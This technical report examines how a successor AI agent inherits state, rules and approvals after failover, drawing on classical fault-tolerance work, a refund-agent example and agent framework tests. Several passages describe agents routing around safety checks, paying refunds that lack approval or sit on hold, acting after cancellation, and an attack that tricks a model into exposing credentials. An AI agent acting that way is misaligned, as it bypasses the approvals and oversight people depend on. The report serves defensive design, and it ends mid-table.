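# Failover of unfinished AI agent tasks: what a successor agent inherits of its predecessor's state, safety constraints and permissions

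## What failover promises, and what an AI agent changes

Failover means handing a failed component's work to a replacement. The idea comes from fault-tolerant distributed computing, which studies how groups of machines can keep working when some of them fail. Engineers use it where an outage would halt a business, as in databases and payment systems. Failover now also matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task on its own. An agent may crash or reach the limit on how much text it can handle, or its user may cancel it partway through, and somebody then starts another agent to finish the task. In this report, the predecessor is the agent that left the task unfinished, and the successor is its replacement. They may run the same model or different ones.

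A replacement database server needs little besides the data, but a successor agent needs to know what its predecessor had already done, what people had told it not to do, which actions were still waiting on a check, and which ones someone had approved. Classical failover methods handle completed work precisely but offer much less for prohibitions, pending checks and approvals, because these rarely come up in ordinary programs.

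### How an agent works, and why it stops

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send a payment or delete a file by itself. It does these things through the harness, an ordinary program around the model. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) describe the loop between the two in *Tracking State Footprints*. The model writes a request for a tool in a special format. The harness finds the request in the model's output, checks that the agent has permission for it, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its next request. Each request is called a tool call, and any change it makes outside the agent, such as a payment, is called an effect.

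The model keeps no record of its own between rounds, so the harness supplies the history of instructions, earlier requests and results each time. This history must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When a long task outgrows the window, the harness can replace the older history with a shorter summary, which is called compaction.

Any of these parts can fail. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a first version that put the harness, the history and the agent's workspace into one container, a sealed-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. Engineers could not tell what had failed, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. The later version keeps the history in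 a log outside the harness, and when a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. This is working failover for agents, at least for the history.

### The example: forty refunds

An agent must pay 40 refunds that total $4,800. It has a spending limit of $5,000 and a standing instruction (a rule that applies for the whole task) to ask before paying any refund above $200. After refund 10, with $1,100 paid, the harness writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the task's state from which work can resume. By then, a manager has approved refund 12, for $320, and refund 23 is on hold for a fraud check.

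The agent continues with refunds 11 to 17, which total $920. Then the process dies just after sending refund 17 ($120), before any response arrives.

The agent has paid refunds 1 to 16, for $1,900 in all. If refund 17 also went through, the total is $2,020. Refunds 18 to 40, worth $2,780, remain. The checkpoint, however, shows only ten refunds paid and $1,100 spent, with an unused approval for refund 12 and a hold on refund 23.

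The lack of confirmation does not show that refund 17 was never sent. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents and controls what each may do, never counts a missing response, a timeout or the death of the process as evidence that an action did not happen. Simply resuming from the checkpoint would cause a larger problem, because the successor would pay refunds 11 to 17 again. If refund 17 had gone through the first time, and refund 23 later cleared its check, the company would pay $5,720 in total, but a running total restored from the checkpoint would finish at $4,800 and stay under the limit throughout.

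### Crash, fail-stop and Byzantine faults

The difficulty of a takeover depends on how the component failed. In a crash fault, the component stops, loses whatever it held in working memory and does nothing more. This can still cause problems, because the other components may have no way to tell a stopped machine from a slow one.

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) bases a design method on a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the failure has visible effects. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) splits this behavior into three properties. The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see. Any other processor can detect that it has halted. Its stable storage survives every failure and stays readable by the others, while the rest of its storage is lost. These properties make takeover almost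 easy, because the surviving processors can detect the halt, read the stable storage and divide the work among themselves.

At the other extreme is the Byzantine fault, in which the component may do anything, including sending out wrong results or colluding with other faulty components. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), explains that a service needs *t* + 1 copies to survive *t* fail-stop failures, because whichever copy remains is right, but 2*t* + 1 if the failures can be Byzantine, because the correct copies have to outvote the faulty ones.

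Real processors have none of the three fail-stop properties, as Schneider acknowledged in 1984, and most do not come close. He proposed approximating a fail-stop processor with several ordinary ones. In his scheme, *k* + 1 processors run the same program side by side, and 2*k* + 1 others each hold a copy of the stable storage. If the running processors send different write requests, something has failed, and the storage processors signal a halt. The scheme works as long as no more than *k* components fail.

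It also depends on healthy copies of a program making identical requests, so it is a poor fit for agents. Two healthy copies of a refund agent might word a customer message differently or process the refunds in a different order. Requiring their outputs to match exactly would constantly halt them.

Agents also do not reliably stop when they fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined published records of failed runs, including 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of the 58, a content filter at the model's provider killed the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The count comes from a mechanical text search of the raw logs, so it does not depend on anyone's judgement, but because the records cover only failed runs, it cannot show how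 common the problem is among runs in general. A supervisor that watched only for silence would have marked those 26 tasks as finished and never started a successor. Other agents keep working long after a mistake, so the saved state contains the mistake too.

### Checkpoints, backups and logs

Fault-tolerant systems prepare for a takeover in a few standard ways.

The simplest method is checkpoint-and-restart. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that periodically saves the state of each process to stable storage. After a failure, the process restarts from a saved state and loses only the work done since. This works well for a scientific calculation, where the only loss is time. In the refund task, the lost work consists of payments, which a restart cannot undo. The survey illustrates the same difficulty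 with a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot take back the notes it has handed out.

*Abstractions for Constructing Dependable Distributed Systems* (Mishra and Schlichting, 1992) counts the primary-backup arrangement among the standard patterns for dependable software. One server does the work and keeps one or more others up to date. If the primary fails, a backup can take over quickly because it already has the current state. The danger is that the primary may only have been slow, in which case two servers are now doing the same job.

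The write-ahead log comes from databases. *Robustness to Crash in a Distributed Database* credits the database researcher Jim Gray with the rule that the log records describing a change must be written to disk before the changed page of data. When a transaction commits, the system forces all its log records into stable storage. After a crash, the database can use them to complete or undo whatever the crash interrupted. Applied to the refund agent, the rule would require the harness to record "refund 17, $120" in a lasting log before it contacts the payment service. The successor would then know that the payment might have gone out, but not whether it had, because the payment service is someone else's system and keeps its records outside this database.

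### What the outside world should see

According to Elnozahy and colleagues, recovery must restore a state that could have occurred in a correct run without the failure, but not necessarily one that did occur. The classical promise is therefore that customers, banks and other machines observe a run that could have happened if nothing had gone wrong. Such a run could give forty customers one refund each, in any order, but it could not give any customer two.

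To keep the promise, before sending anything out, a system must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. This is the output commit problem. The outside world may also be unable to supply an input twice, so a common practice is to save each input before the program acts on it. The manager's approval of refund 12 is an input of this kind, since the manager may have gone home by the time it is needed again.

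The promise has limits even for ordinary software. Elnozahy and colleagues restrict their survey to fail-stop failures and leave out Byzantine ones. The promise also depends on what counts as a "correct run". For a conventional program, the code determines which runs are possible, and testing can establish whether those runs are acceptable. An agent's possible runs include bad ones, since a model that has read the instruction to ask before paying more than $200 may still pay $320 without asking. If "could have occurred" meant only that the model might have done it, almost any takeover would pass. For agents, somebody therefore has to specify which runs count as correct, in rules recorded separately from the model's behaviour.

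### What the promise assumes about the program

The classical methods also depend on assumptions about the program they restart. Agents weaken all of these assumptions, some more than others, and some of this weakening can be avoided.

**The program's rules are in its code.** In a conventional refund program, "ask above $200" is a line of code that compares two numbers. A crash wipes the program's memory, but the restart loads the same code, including the rule. In an agent, the same rule may exist only as a sentence in the context window. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write standing instructions in a file that the harness loads at the start of every conversation, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the model treats them "as context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, users need a hook, a small program that the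 harness runs before a tool call.

How a rule survives a restart therefore depends on where people put it. A hook survives if the successor's harness has the same hook. An instruction in a file comes back when the new harness loads the file. An instruction that a user typed mid-task exists only in the history, and a summary of that history may omit it. Even an instruction that reaches the successor word for word works only by influencing what the model writes.

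**The program's steps can be repeated exactly or recorded.** Recovery theory requires only what Elnozahy and colleagues call the piecewise deterministic assumption, which is weaker than full predictability. It holds that between unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, a program always does the same thing from the same starting point, and that the system can identify every such event and log enough to reproduce it. The system can then recover a process by replay, re-running it with the logged events in their original order.

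A language model is unpredictable at nearly every step because it normally picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by probability. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it take the most probable piece every time, yet commercial services still return different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. In a model server, that order depends on how many requests the server handles together, which depends on how busy it is. The company's fix is to write the calculations so that the number of requests handled together doesn't affect the result. That would remove this source of variation, but it is of limited help with failover, because identical output requires the same input and the same model, and a successor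 may start from a summary or run a different model.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause it to repeat a payment. An agent transfers $500 and attaches a unique reference number, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request. The recipient's service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank pays again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test was small and used a simulated bank and a single model. A conventional program would make the same mistake if it generated a new random number after restarting, but a programmer can find the line that generates the number and have the program save the result before sending the request. When a model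 rewrites a request, any part of it may change, including the reference number, the wording and the choice of tool.

The "or recorded" half of the assumption holds up better. Mraz and colleagues propose logging every model output and tool response, so that a replayed task uses the recorded results up to the point of failure instead of calling the model again. The classical theory can treat a logged model output like any other unpredictable event. With such a log, the successor would recover requests 11 to 17 exactly as the predecessor wrote them. At refund 18 the log ends and the model has to write something new. From there on, the log can't ensure that the successor decides as the predecessor would have.

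**Its identity is separate from its memory.** A conventional payment server proves its identity with a credential, a key or token that its operators supply from outside. Wiping the server's memory does not change what it may do, and restoring an old copy does not give back a right it has since lost. In an agent, identity and memory can overlap. The same model may serve thousands of unrelated tasks, and an agent is the refund agent largely because of its history. Credentials can also end up in the agent's surroundings. In Anthropic's early design, they sat in the same container as the code the model wrote, so an attacker who tricked the model into reading its own environment could take them and start new sessions. The company moved them to a vault outside the container. For outside tools, a separate program now fetches the credential and makes the call, so the credential never reaches the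 model or the harness.

That largely restores the separation for credentials, but not for an approval that exists only as a line in the history. Restoring an old history brings that line back even if the agent has already acted on it.

### Four things to inherit

The phrase "restoring the agent's state" is too coarse to describe all this. Mraz and colleagues sort state by where it is held: in the agent, in the orchestrating program, or in outside systems. This helps to decide what a system can restore, and they conclude, among other things, that the agent's context, once lost, can only be generated again. For safety, what each inherited item does matters more than where it is held.

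Task state is the record of what is done and what is left. Instructions and conditions govern how the agent may do the rest. They include standing instructions and pending conditions, which are requirements already found to apply to one action but not yet met, such as the fraud check on refund 23. A permission is what the surrounding system will let the agent do, regardless of what anyone has told it. An approval is consent from a person or authority to one particular action.

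| | In the refund task when the process dies | After a plain restart from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Task state | Refunds 1 to 16 paid, refund 17 uncertain, 18 to 40 left | Refunds 1 to 10 paid, 11 to 40 left |
| Instructions and conditions | Ask above $200; refund 23 waits for a fraud check | Both present, if the checkpoint holds the full text |
| Permissions | Payments up to $5,000, with $1,900 or $2,020 spent | Whatever access the system gives the new process, perhaps with a total of $1,100 |
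| Approvals | Refund 12 approved and paid | Refund 12 approved and apparently unpaid |

A successor can have any combination of these. For example, a successor with a valid payment credential has permission to pay a $320 refund, and the payment service will accept the request. But the standing instruction still requires the successor to ask first, and the manager's approval covers only refund 12.

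Task state and conditions are the easiest to confuse, because a list of unfinished work looks complete even without the reasons why each item is unfinished. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading it. When the scanning service goes down, the agent may find another scanner or call the upload tool directly. The task looks complete either way, but if the agent uploads directly, nobody has checked the file. A conventional program would more likely have stopped with an error, unless a programmer had written in the workaround. A successor agent faces the same choice with less information. If it inherits only the entry "not yet paid" for refund 23, paying the refund looks like the obvious next step.

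## Saving an agent's work so that another can continue it

The refund agent's checkpoint was seven refunds out of date when the process failed, and nothing else had recorded the work done since that checkpoint. Saving more often would leave fewer refunds unrecorded, but a payment could still go out after the last save. A successor therefore needs an occasional copy of the whole task and a running log of everything done since the latest copy.

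### What to save

For an agent, the copy and the log together should contain:

- the conversation as the model last saw it, including any summary that replaced older messages
- the files the agent has changed and the environment it works in
- every model output in full, because asking the model again may give a different one
- every tool result, because an outside service may not give the same answer twice
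- each request to an outside service, written down before the harness sends it, as in a write-ahead log

Mraz and colleagues give an example of what is lost when the model's outputs aren't saved. A coding agent crashes after thinking through several possible edits but before making any. The repository is unharmed, but there is no record of what the agent had decided, so a restarted agent must redo the reasoning or guess at it from whatever half-finished changes it finds.

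The record also has to survive the failure. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that what counts as "stable storage" depends on which failures a system must survive. A local disk is enough if the machine will recover, but if the machine may be permanently lost, the record must be stored elsewhere.

### Making the parts agree

A harness may save different parts of a task at different moments. Suppose it copies the conversation just before refund 11 is paid and the spending ledger just after. A successor restored from these copies would have a conversation in which the refund is still due and a ledger that already records the payment.

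*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how to avoid such mismatches without stopping the system. In its example, two processes, *p* and *q*, pass a single token back and forth. If someone records *p* while it holds the token, and then records the channel after *p* has sent it, the combined record contains two tokens, which no real run could produce. Recording the channel first and *p* afterwards can produce a record with no token.

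The inconsistency comes from counting messages at different times. Let *n* be the number of messages *p* had sent when its own state was recorded, and *n′* the number it had sent when the channel's state was recorded. A snapshot is consistent only if *n* = *n′*, and a similar condition applies at the receiving end. Every message that a consistent snapshot records as received must therefore also be recorded as sent, though some sent messages may not have been received yet.

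A process records its state and then sends a special message, called a marker, down each outgoing channel before it sends anything else. If a process receives a marker before it has recorded its state, it records its state and treats the channel the marker arrived on as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it saves the messages that arrived on that channel after the recording and before the marker. The method assumes that channels lose nothing and deliver messages in order.

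The recorded state may never have existed at any single moment. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could still have reached it from its state when the recording began, and could then have gone on to its state when the recording ended. Their proof reorders events. If an event that happened after one process recorded its state comes directly before an event that happened before another process recorded its own, the two can be swapped, because no message connects them.

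The main obstacle for agents is that every participant has to pass the markers along. A harness, a file store and several agents under one operator could all do this, but an outside service such as a bank will not, so a snapshot can cover only the operator's own components.

A single agent can avoid most of this by copying everything during a pause between tool calls, when no request is under way. A group of agents is harder to pause. If they save independently, rolling one back can cancel a message that another has already acted on, which forces the second back too. This can set off further rollbacks, possibly to the start of the task, a problem known as the domino effect.

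### Logging between snapshots

Elnozahy and colleagues consider checkpoints alone a poor fit for programs that often interact with the outside world, and almost all of the refund agent's work is such interaction. These programs also need a log of the unpredictable events since the last checkpoint. The remaining question is how soon each event must be logged.

Suppose a second agent writes letters to the customers. The refund agent's model decides to send refund 15 to a customer's new card, and the harness sends this decision to the letter agent before saving the model's output. The refund agent then crashes before paying the refund. Its successor finds no record of the decision and runs the model again, and this time the model chooses the old card.

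The letter agent now holds an orphan message, one that the recovered system cannot be relied on to send again. The agent therefore has to roll back too, although it never failed. If the letter is already in the post, rolling back won't help. To avoid this, which is known as the output-commit problem, the system should have held the letter until the decision behind it was saved to disk.

In pessimistic logging, a process stops until an event is on disk, and only then can the event's effects be seen outside the process. In optimistic logging, the process continues before the event is on disk, which is faster when nothing fails but makes recovery harder. Causal logging aims to combine low overhead with simpler recovery.

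Strom and Yemini, whom Elnozahy and colleagues cite for the output-commit problem, developed the optimistic approach. The patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes how it tracks dependencies. Each process numbers the messages it handles. Every message it sends carries a list giving, for each process in the system, the number of the latest message handled there on which the new message depends. The receiver merges that list with its own by keeping the larger number for each process. After a crash, the lists show which processes depended on something that was lost. A message may leave the system only once everything it depends on is in stable storage.

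Most agents have little reason to take on this complexity. A model call usually takes seconds, so waiting for a disk write adds almost no delay by comparison. Pessimistic logging is the sensible default, at least before any tool call that changes something outside the agent.

### Durable execution

Durable execution makes these methods available to ordinary programmers. It separates the orchestrating code, which decides what to do next, from the functions that interact with the outside world, often called activities. The orchestrating code must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same steps in the same order.

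Temporal is a platform for programs that must survive crashes. Its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains the method using a pizza order as an example.

1. A worker, the process that runs the code, adds up the price. It then asks the Temporal service to schedule an activity that finds the distance to the customer.
2. The service writes the request and, later, the result into a lasting event history. It does the same for a half-hour timer and for the bill.
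3. The worker dies partway through. After a timeout, ten seconds by default, the service schedules the work again.
4. A worker fetches the history and runs the code from the first line with the original input. When the code asks for the distance, the worker finds the matching entry and uses the recorded answer.
5. At the first request with no match in the history, the worker goes back to doing things for real.

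Microsoft's Durable Functions uses the same method and replays even when nothing has crashed. The orchestrating code runs again from the start each time it resumes after waiting for a result. In Microsoft's sample program, which greets three cities, the orchestrating code starts four times, but each greeting runs only once. Mistral's *Events* describes the same log-and-replay design in the AI company's workflow product.

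Replay fails if the orchestrating code makes a random choice. Temporal's example is a reporting program that draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if it is 50 or more. The first time, it draws 84 and sleeps. During replay it draws 14, skips the sleep and asks for the report, but the history has a timer at that point, so the worker can't continue. By default Temporal keeps retrying, which gives a programmer time to fix the code.

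Calling a language model inside the orchestrating code would cause the same failure. Temporal lists language model calls, database queries and web requests as unpredictable operations that belong in activities. In an agent built this way, the harness's loop is the orchestrating code, and every model call and tool call is an activity with a recorded result.

Let *s*ₖ be the state of the harness after step *k*, and *r*ₖ the recorded result of that step, either a model output or a tool response. The harness's deterministic code *f* computes *s*ₖ = *f*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *r*ₖ). The same starting state and the same results *r*₁ to *r*ₖ therefore give the same *s*ₖ, even if the model's original outputs were random. This guarantee ends at step *k* because step *k* + 1 has no recorded result.

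In the refund task, a replay would pass through refunds 1 to 16 without running the model or moving any money. It would then reach refund 17, where the predecessor stopped and the history contains the request but no result. An automatic retry there could pay the customer twice. Since replay never calls the model, the successor could run a different model from refund 18 onwards, and that model would be continuing a conversation it had not written.

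Replay also requires the successor's code to be compatible with its predecessor's. Suppose the crash prompts an engineer to add a safety rule to the code, requiring a fraud query before every payment above $100. During replay, the new code would make a fraud query where the history has a payment, and replay would stop. To avoid this, the engineer would have to use Temporal's versioning so that the new check starts only after the recorded part.

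### Re-running an interrupted step

The more work a developer puts into one recorded step, the more is in doubt after a crash. An activity that crashes midway has no result in the history, so a retry starts it from its first line. If the crash happens during refund 17 and each refund is its own activity, only that refund is uncertain. If one activity covers refunds 11 to 20, the retry starts at refund 11, even though refunds 11 to 16 have already been paid.

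According to Mraz and colleagues, early agent frameworks such as ChatDev and LangChain had to restart the whole plan after a failure partway through, and users had to manage saved state and repeated requests themselves. Re-running a step is harmless when it only reads or calculates. When a step includes a model call, the second attempt may take a different route, so the successor can't assume that it will repeat the same requests.

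### What two current products restore

Anthropic launched Managed Agents in April 2026. The hosted service handles session storage, credentials and error recovery for developers (InfoQ, 2026). The session is a log that the harness can only append to. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log contains every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a run at any point.

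In Anthropic's engineering account, replacing a crashed harness takes only a few commands. `wake(sessionId)` starts the new harness, `getSession(id)` fetches the log, and `emitEvent(id, event)` adds events during the work. Anthropic does not specify whether a request reaches the log before it reaches the outside service. For refund 17, that order determines whether the successor has any record of the payment.

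The container where the agent runs code is replaceable too. If it fails, the harness reports a tool-call error to the model, and if the model retries, the system can build a new container from a standard recipe. The recipe recreates only the starting environment, so files the agent has edited since then need saving separately.

The log also protects against losing information through compaction. Anthropic's engineers note that it is hard to know in advance which parts of a conversation later steps will need. The full events stay in the session after the harness removes them from the model's context window, and the harness can fetch any stretch of them again, such as the messages just before a particular action.

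Claude Code saves its sessions as transcript files on the user's own machine by default, which protects against a crashed process but not a lost disk. According to Anthropic's documentation, resuming a session restores the messages, tool calls and results. If the session was compacted, Claude Code loads the latest summary instead of the messages it covers, along with any messages that were not summarised. The session normally continues on the same model.

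A tool call that was still running when the process ended does not run again. Refund 17 therefore won't be paid a second time automatically, but the successor still has to find out what happened to the first payment. If the process ended before background commands finished, the model receives notes saying so along with the user's next message.

Tool restrictions are less certain to carry over. A user can start a session as a configured agent, such as one that can read files but not change them, and a resumed session keeps those limits. But if Claude Code can't find the agent's definition, it resumes with the default tools and shows a warning. The warning may be enough for a person at a keyboard, but in an unattended takeover there may be nobody to read it. The user also has to supply some launch options again, including extra settings files and connections to outside tools. The permission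 mode, which governs what Claude may do without asking, depends on how the user resumes.

An unfinished goal carries over, but its turn count, timer and baseline for counting tokens (the units of text a model processes) reset. If someone resumes the same session in two terminals without making a copy, messages from both are interleaved in one transcript.

### How well a successor can use the record

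A complete record does not guarantee that a successor can work from it. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much effort agents spend rediscovering what a predecessor already knew.

The researchers took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for checking repairs. A predecessor agent running the model Qwen started each task. The researchers froze its work after the first edit to the source code, again after the first test or build result that followed, and, in the 31 tasks where this happened, a third time after the first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 handoff points.

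At each point a successor received the same files and the original task, with one of four forms of handover:

- the repository only, with no history
- the raw trace of everything the predecessor had done
- a free-form summary
- structured notes with fixed fields for things like changed files, test evidence, remaining doubts and a recommended next action

The three successor models, Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, each did 724 takeover runs. All three are fairly small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters. Their instructions were to treat any history as evidence to check.

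Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved, the median number of agent events (model actions and tool results), and the median number of prompt tokens (text given to the model) over the whole takeover.

| Successor | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%; 99; 1.63M | 52.5%; 41; 811k | 51.4%; 53; 602k | 50.8%; 55; 660k |
| Gemma | 42.5%; 49; 738k | 49.2%; 21; 300k | 44.2%; 33; 319k | 43.6%; 39; 317k |
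| Devstral | 34.3%; 175; 3.94M | 49.2%; 73; 1.66M | 43.6%; 123; 2.30M | 44.8%; 125; 2.30M |

Any form of history saved effort, reducing median events by 20 to 59 percent and prompt tokens by 42 to 63 percent. The raw trace made the first prompt much longer (a median of 87,000 characters, against about 10,000 for either kind of notes), but successors explored so much less that they read less text overall. The saving from notes is somewhat overstated because the figures leave out the work of writing them. A model wrote the notes from the event log after the interruption, so the method could also work for a predecessor that had crashed, provided its log survived.

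The efficiency result held when KC and Budathoki repeated takeovers at 40 of the points, three times each. In a larger set of 6,120 runs, each of the three models also served as predecessor, and the raw trace reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings.

The effect on solving tasks was smaller. Raw traces improved results by a statistically significant amount for all three successors, but notes did so only for Devstral. The overall rates overstate how well the successors took over, because at 61 of the 181 takeover points the predecessor had already fixed the bug and the successor only had to leave the fix intact. At the 110 points where work remained and nothing that had worked before was broken, Qwen solved 26 tasks from the repository alone and 31 with its best form of history. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than without notes.

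KC and Budathoki looked at individual runs to see what went wrong. Some notes described the work in general terms but left out an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Some successors trusted the predecessor's interpretation and followed it to a dead end. Raw traces could hide useful evidence among irrelevant detail. In one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that received them failed, while successors given the raw trace or the summary solved the task. In another, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug and the relevant test and recorded the predecessor's doubts about its partial fix.

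The study measures whether successors finish the work and at what cost, but not whether they follow the task's rules. If a user had told the first agent to ask before deleting a file and its successor deleted the file without asking, the run would still count as a success if the tests passed. Every successor received the original task word for word, so it would see any rule stated there. A rule added midway would reach it only through the trace or the notes, and the structured form has no field for prohibitions or approvals.

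Lost information is also relatively easy to recover in coding, since a successor can rerun the tests to learn what its predecessor knew. The refund agent's successor can query the payment service to find out which refunds went out, but the service has no record of why refund 23 is on hold.

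## Making sure the old agent has stopped

A complete record is of little use if the predecessor is still working. In the refund task, we know only that responses stopped arriving. The process may have died, or it may be stuck on a slow disk and about to send refund 18 at the same moment as its successor.

### Dead or slow

A system is asynchronous if nothing limits how long a message or a computing step may take. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson assume that no process in such a system can tell whether another has died or is just running very slowly. They prove that if one process may die unannounced, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement on a single yes-or-no question, even if the network delivers every message exactly once.

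The proof constructs an endless run in which no process decides. A state is "bivalent" if both answers are still possible from it. Some starting state must be bivalent. Otherwise, if the inputs were changed one process at a time, one of these changes would flip the answer. But if the process with the changed input had crashed at the start, the others would have no information about its input and could not give different answers. From any bivalent state, messages can be delivered in an order that includes the next waiting message and still leaves both answers possible. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and no process crashes, but no process ever decides.

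Choosing which agent owns a task is a consensus problem, so a rule that never gives the task to two agents could, with bad enough timing, leave it with nobody. Fischer and colleagues concluded that real systems need some assumption about timing or a weaker guarantee about finishing.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg assume that failure detectors make mistakes. In their example, every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If none arrives before a timeout, the receiver suspects the sender of having crashed. If one arrives later, the receiver clears the sender and lengthens the timeout. A useful detector must eventually suspect every crashed process and keep its false suspicions within some limit. Quite weak limits are enough for the processes to reach agreement, as long as most of them are working. If the detector doesn't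 meet even those limits, the processes may never reach a decision, but they won't reach conflicting ones. An agent takeover should likewise be designed so that a wrong suspicion can delay the task but cannot cause a payment to be made twice.

Agents are often silent when nothing is wrong. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) describes agents that wait three days for a person to click "approve". The harness should therefore send a heartbeat on a timer, whatever the model is doing. This heartbeat shows only that the harness is running. In the 26 Magentic-One runs where a content filter stopped the orchestrator, the harness still issued a final answer.

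A supervisor that suspects an agent has stopped can also force it to stop. Chandra and Toueg mention Isis, an early toolkit for fault-tolerant programs, which forced a process to crash if it had been wrongly suspected of crashing. A supervisor can similarly destroy the predecessor's container before starting the successor. This is worth doing where the operator controls the machine, but the order to destroy the container may arrive late, and it cannot recall a payment request that has already been sent.

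### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, so a crashed agent cannot keep a task forever. A fencing token is a number that goes up each time the lease changes hands. Suppose the predecessor froze for 45 seconds just before sending refund 17, instead of crashing after sending it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The predecessor's harness takes a 30-second lease on the refund task and receives token 33. |
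| 5 s | The harness confirms that the lease is valid, then freezes before sending refund 17. |
| 30 s | The lease expires. |
| 31 s | The successor's harness takes the lease and receives token 34. |
| 35 s | The successor sends its first request with token 34. The payment service stores 34 as the highest number for this task. |
| 50 s | The predecessor wakes and sends refund 17 with token 33. The payment service compares 33 with 34 and refuses. |

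Kleppmann (2016) explains the method with the same two token numbers. Without tokens, the late refund would go through, and the customer would receive refund 17 twice if the successor had already paid it.

The predecessor checked its lease with 25 seconds left on it. Checking closer to the payment would not have solved the problem, because a process can freeze between its last check and its next action. The network can also add a delay. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. The service that carries out the action therefore has to make the comparison itself, at the moment it acts.

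The successor should also have the payment service record the new token before it checks what has already happened. Until the service receives token 34, it will still accept token 33. If the successor first checks whether refund 17 went out, the answer may be "no", and the predecessor's request may still arrive a second later and be accepted.

The numbers must never decrease, even if the machine that issues them fails. Kleppmann's main complaint about Redlock, a widely implemented locking algorithm, is that it gives each holder a random value, and random values have no order. Machines that share a counter must agree on its value, which is again the problem Fischer and colleagues studied. ZooKeeper, a coordination service that Kleppmann recommends, handles this agreement, and Hazelcast builds the numbers into its own lock.

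If an outside payment service has no field for such a number, the operator has to put the check somewhere else. Van Dongen, who writes for the durable-execution vendor Restate, wants the task's log to reject entries from an agent that has been replaced. That alone cannot prevent a late payment, because the predecessor may log refund 17, freeze, and send it after resuming. But if the harness logs every request first and sends only those the log accepts, the successor can find in the log every request that could still arrive late.

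### An outdated plan at Amazon

In October 2025, a delayed worker caused a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the program that maintains the DNS records, or network addresses, of DynamoDB. Many other services rely on this database. A component called the Planner keeps producing new plans for the addresses. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the system still works if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place.

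Late on October 19, one Enactor had unusual delays and kept retrying. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting very old plans. At that moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct earlier but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every network address for the service and left the records in a state that the automation could not repair.

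Engineers had to fix the records by hand. Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted into the next afternoon. Each Enactor made its changes in a transaction, so two of them could not mix their updates, but this did not stop the older plan from arriving last. The plans already had generation numbers, which would have worked as fencing tokens if the system had compared them at every write and refused the older plan.

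The outage also exposed a weakness of leases. The programs that manage Amazon's physical servers hold a lease on each one and need DynamoDB to keep it. While DynamoDB was down, these leases gradually expired. When it came back, the programs had so many leases to set up again that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the programs, and they did not have all the leases back until 5:28 a.m., about three hours after DynamoDB recovered. In the same way, if an agent service keeps its leases in one database and that database is down for longer than a lease lasts, every healthy agent loses its task.

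### Stop buttons in agent frameworks

So far the predecessor has failed or frozen. It may also be running normally when someone presses "cancel", and then the framework it runs on has to stop it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, breaks what an operator would expect into four clauses:

- **Approval:** no action that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never happens.
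- **Resumption:** each action happens at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has seen the stop, no further action of the run takes effect.

No vendor formally promises these, but the controls' names and documentation suggest them. Khan tested six frameworks using small scripted programs with no language model, so the results reflect the frameworks alone.

| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after a cancel | Action after a timeout |
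|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | No result | Yes, from a worker thread | Action completes before the error appears |
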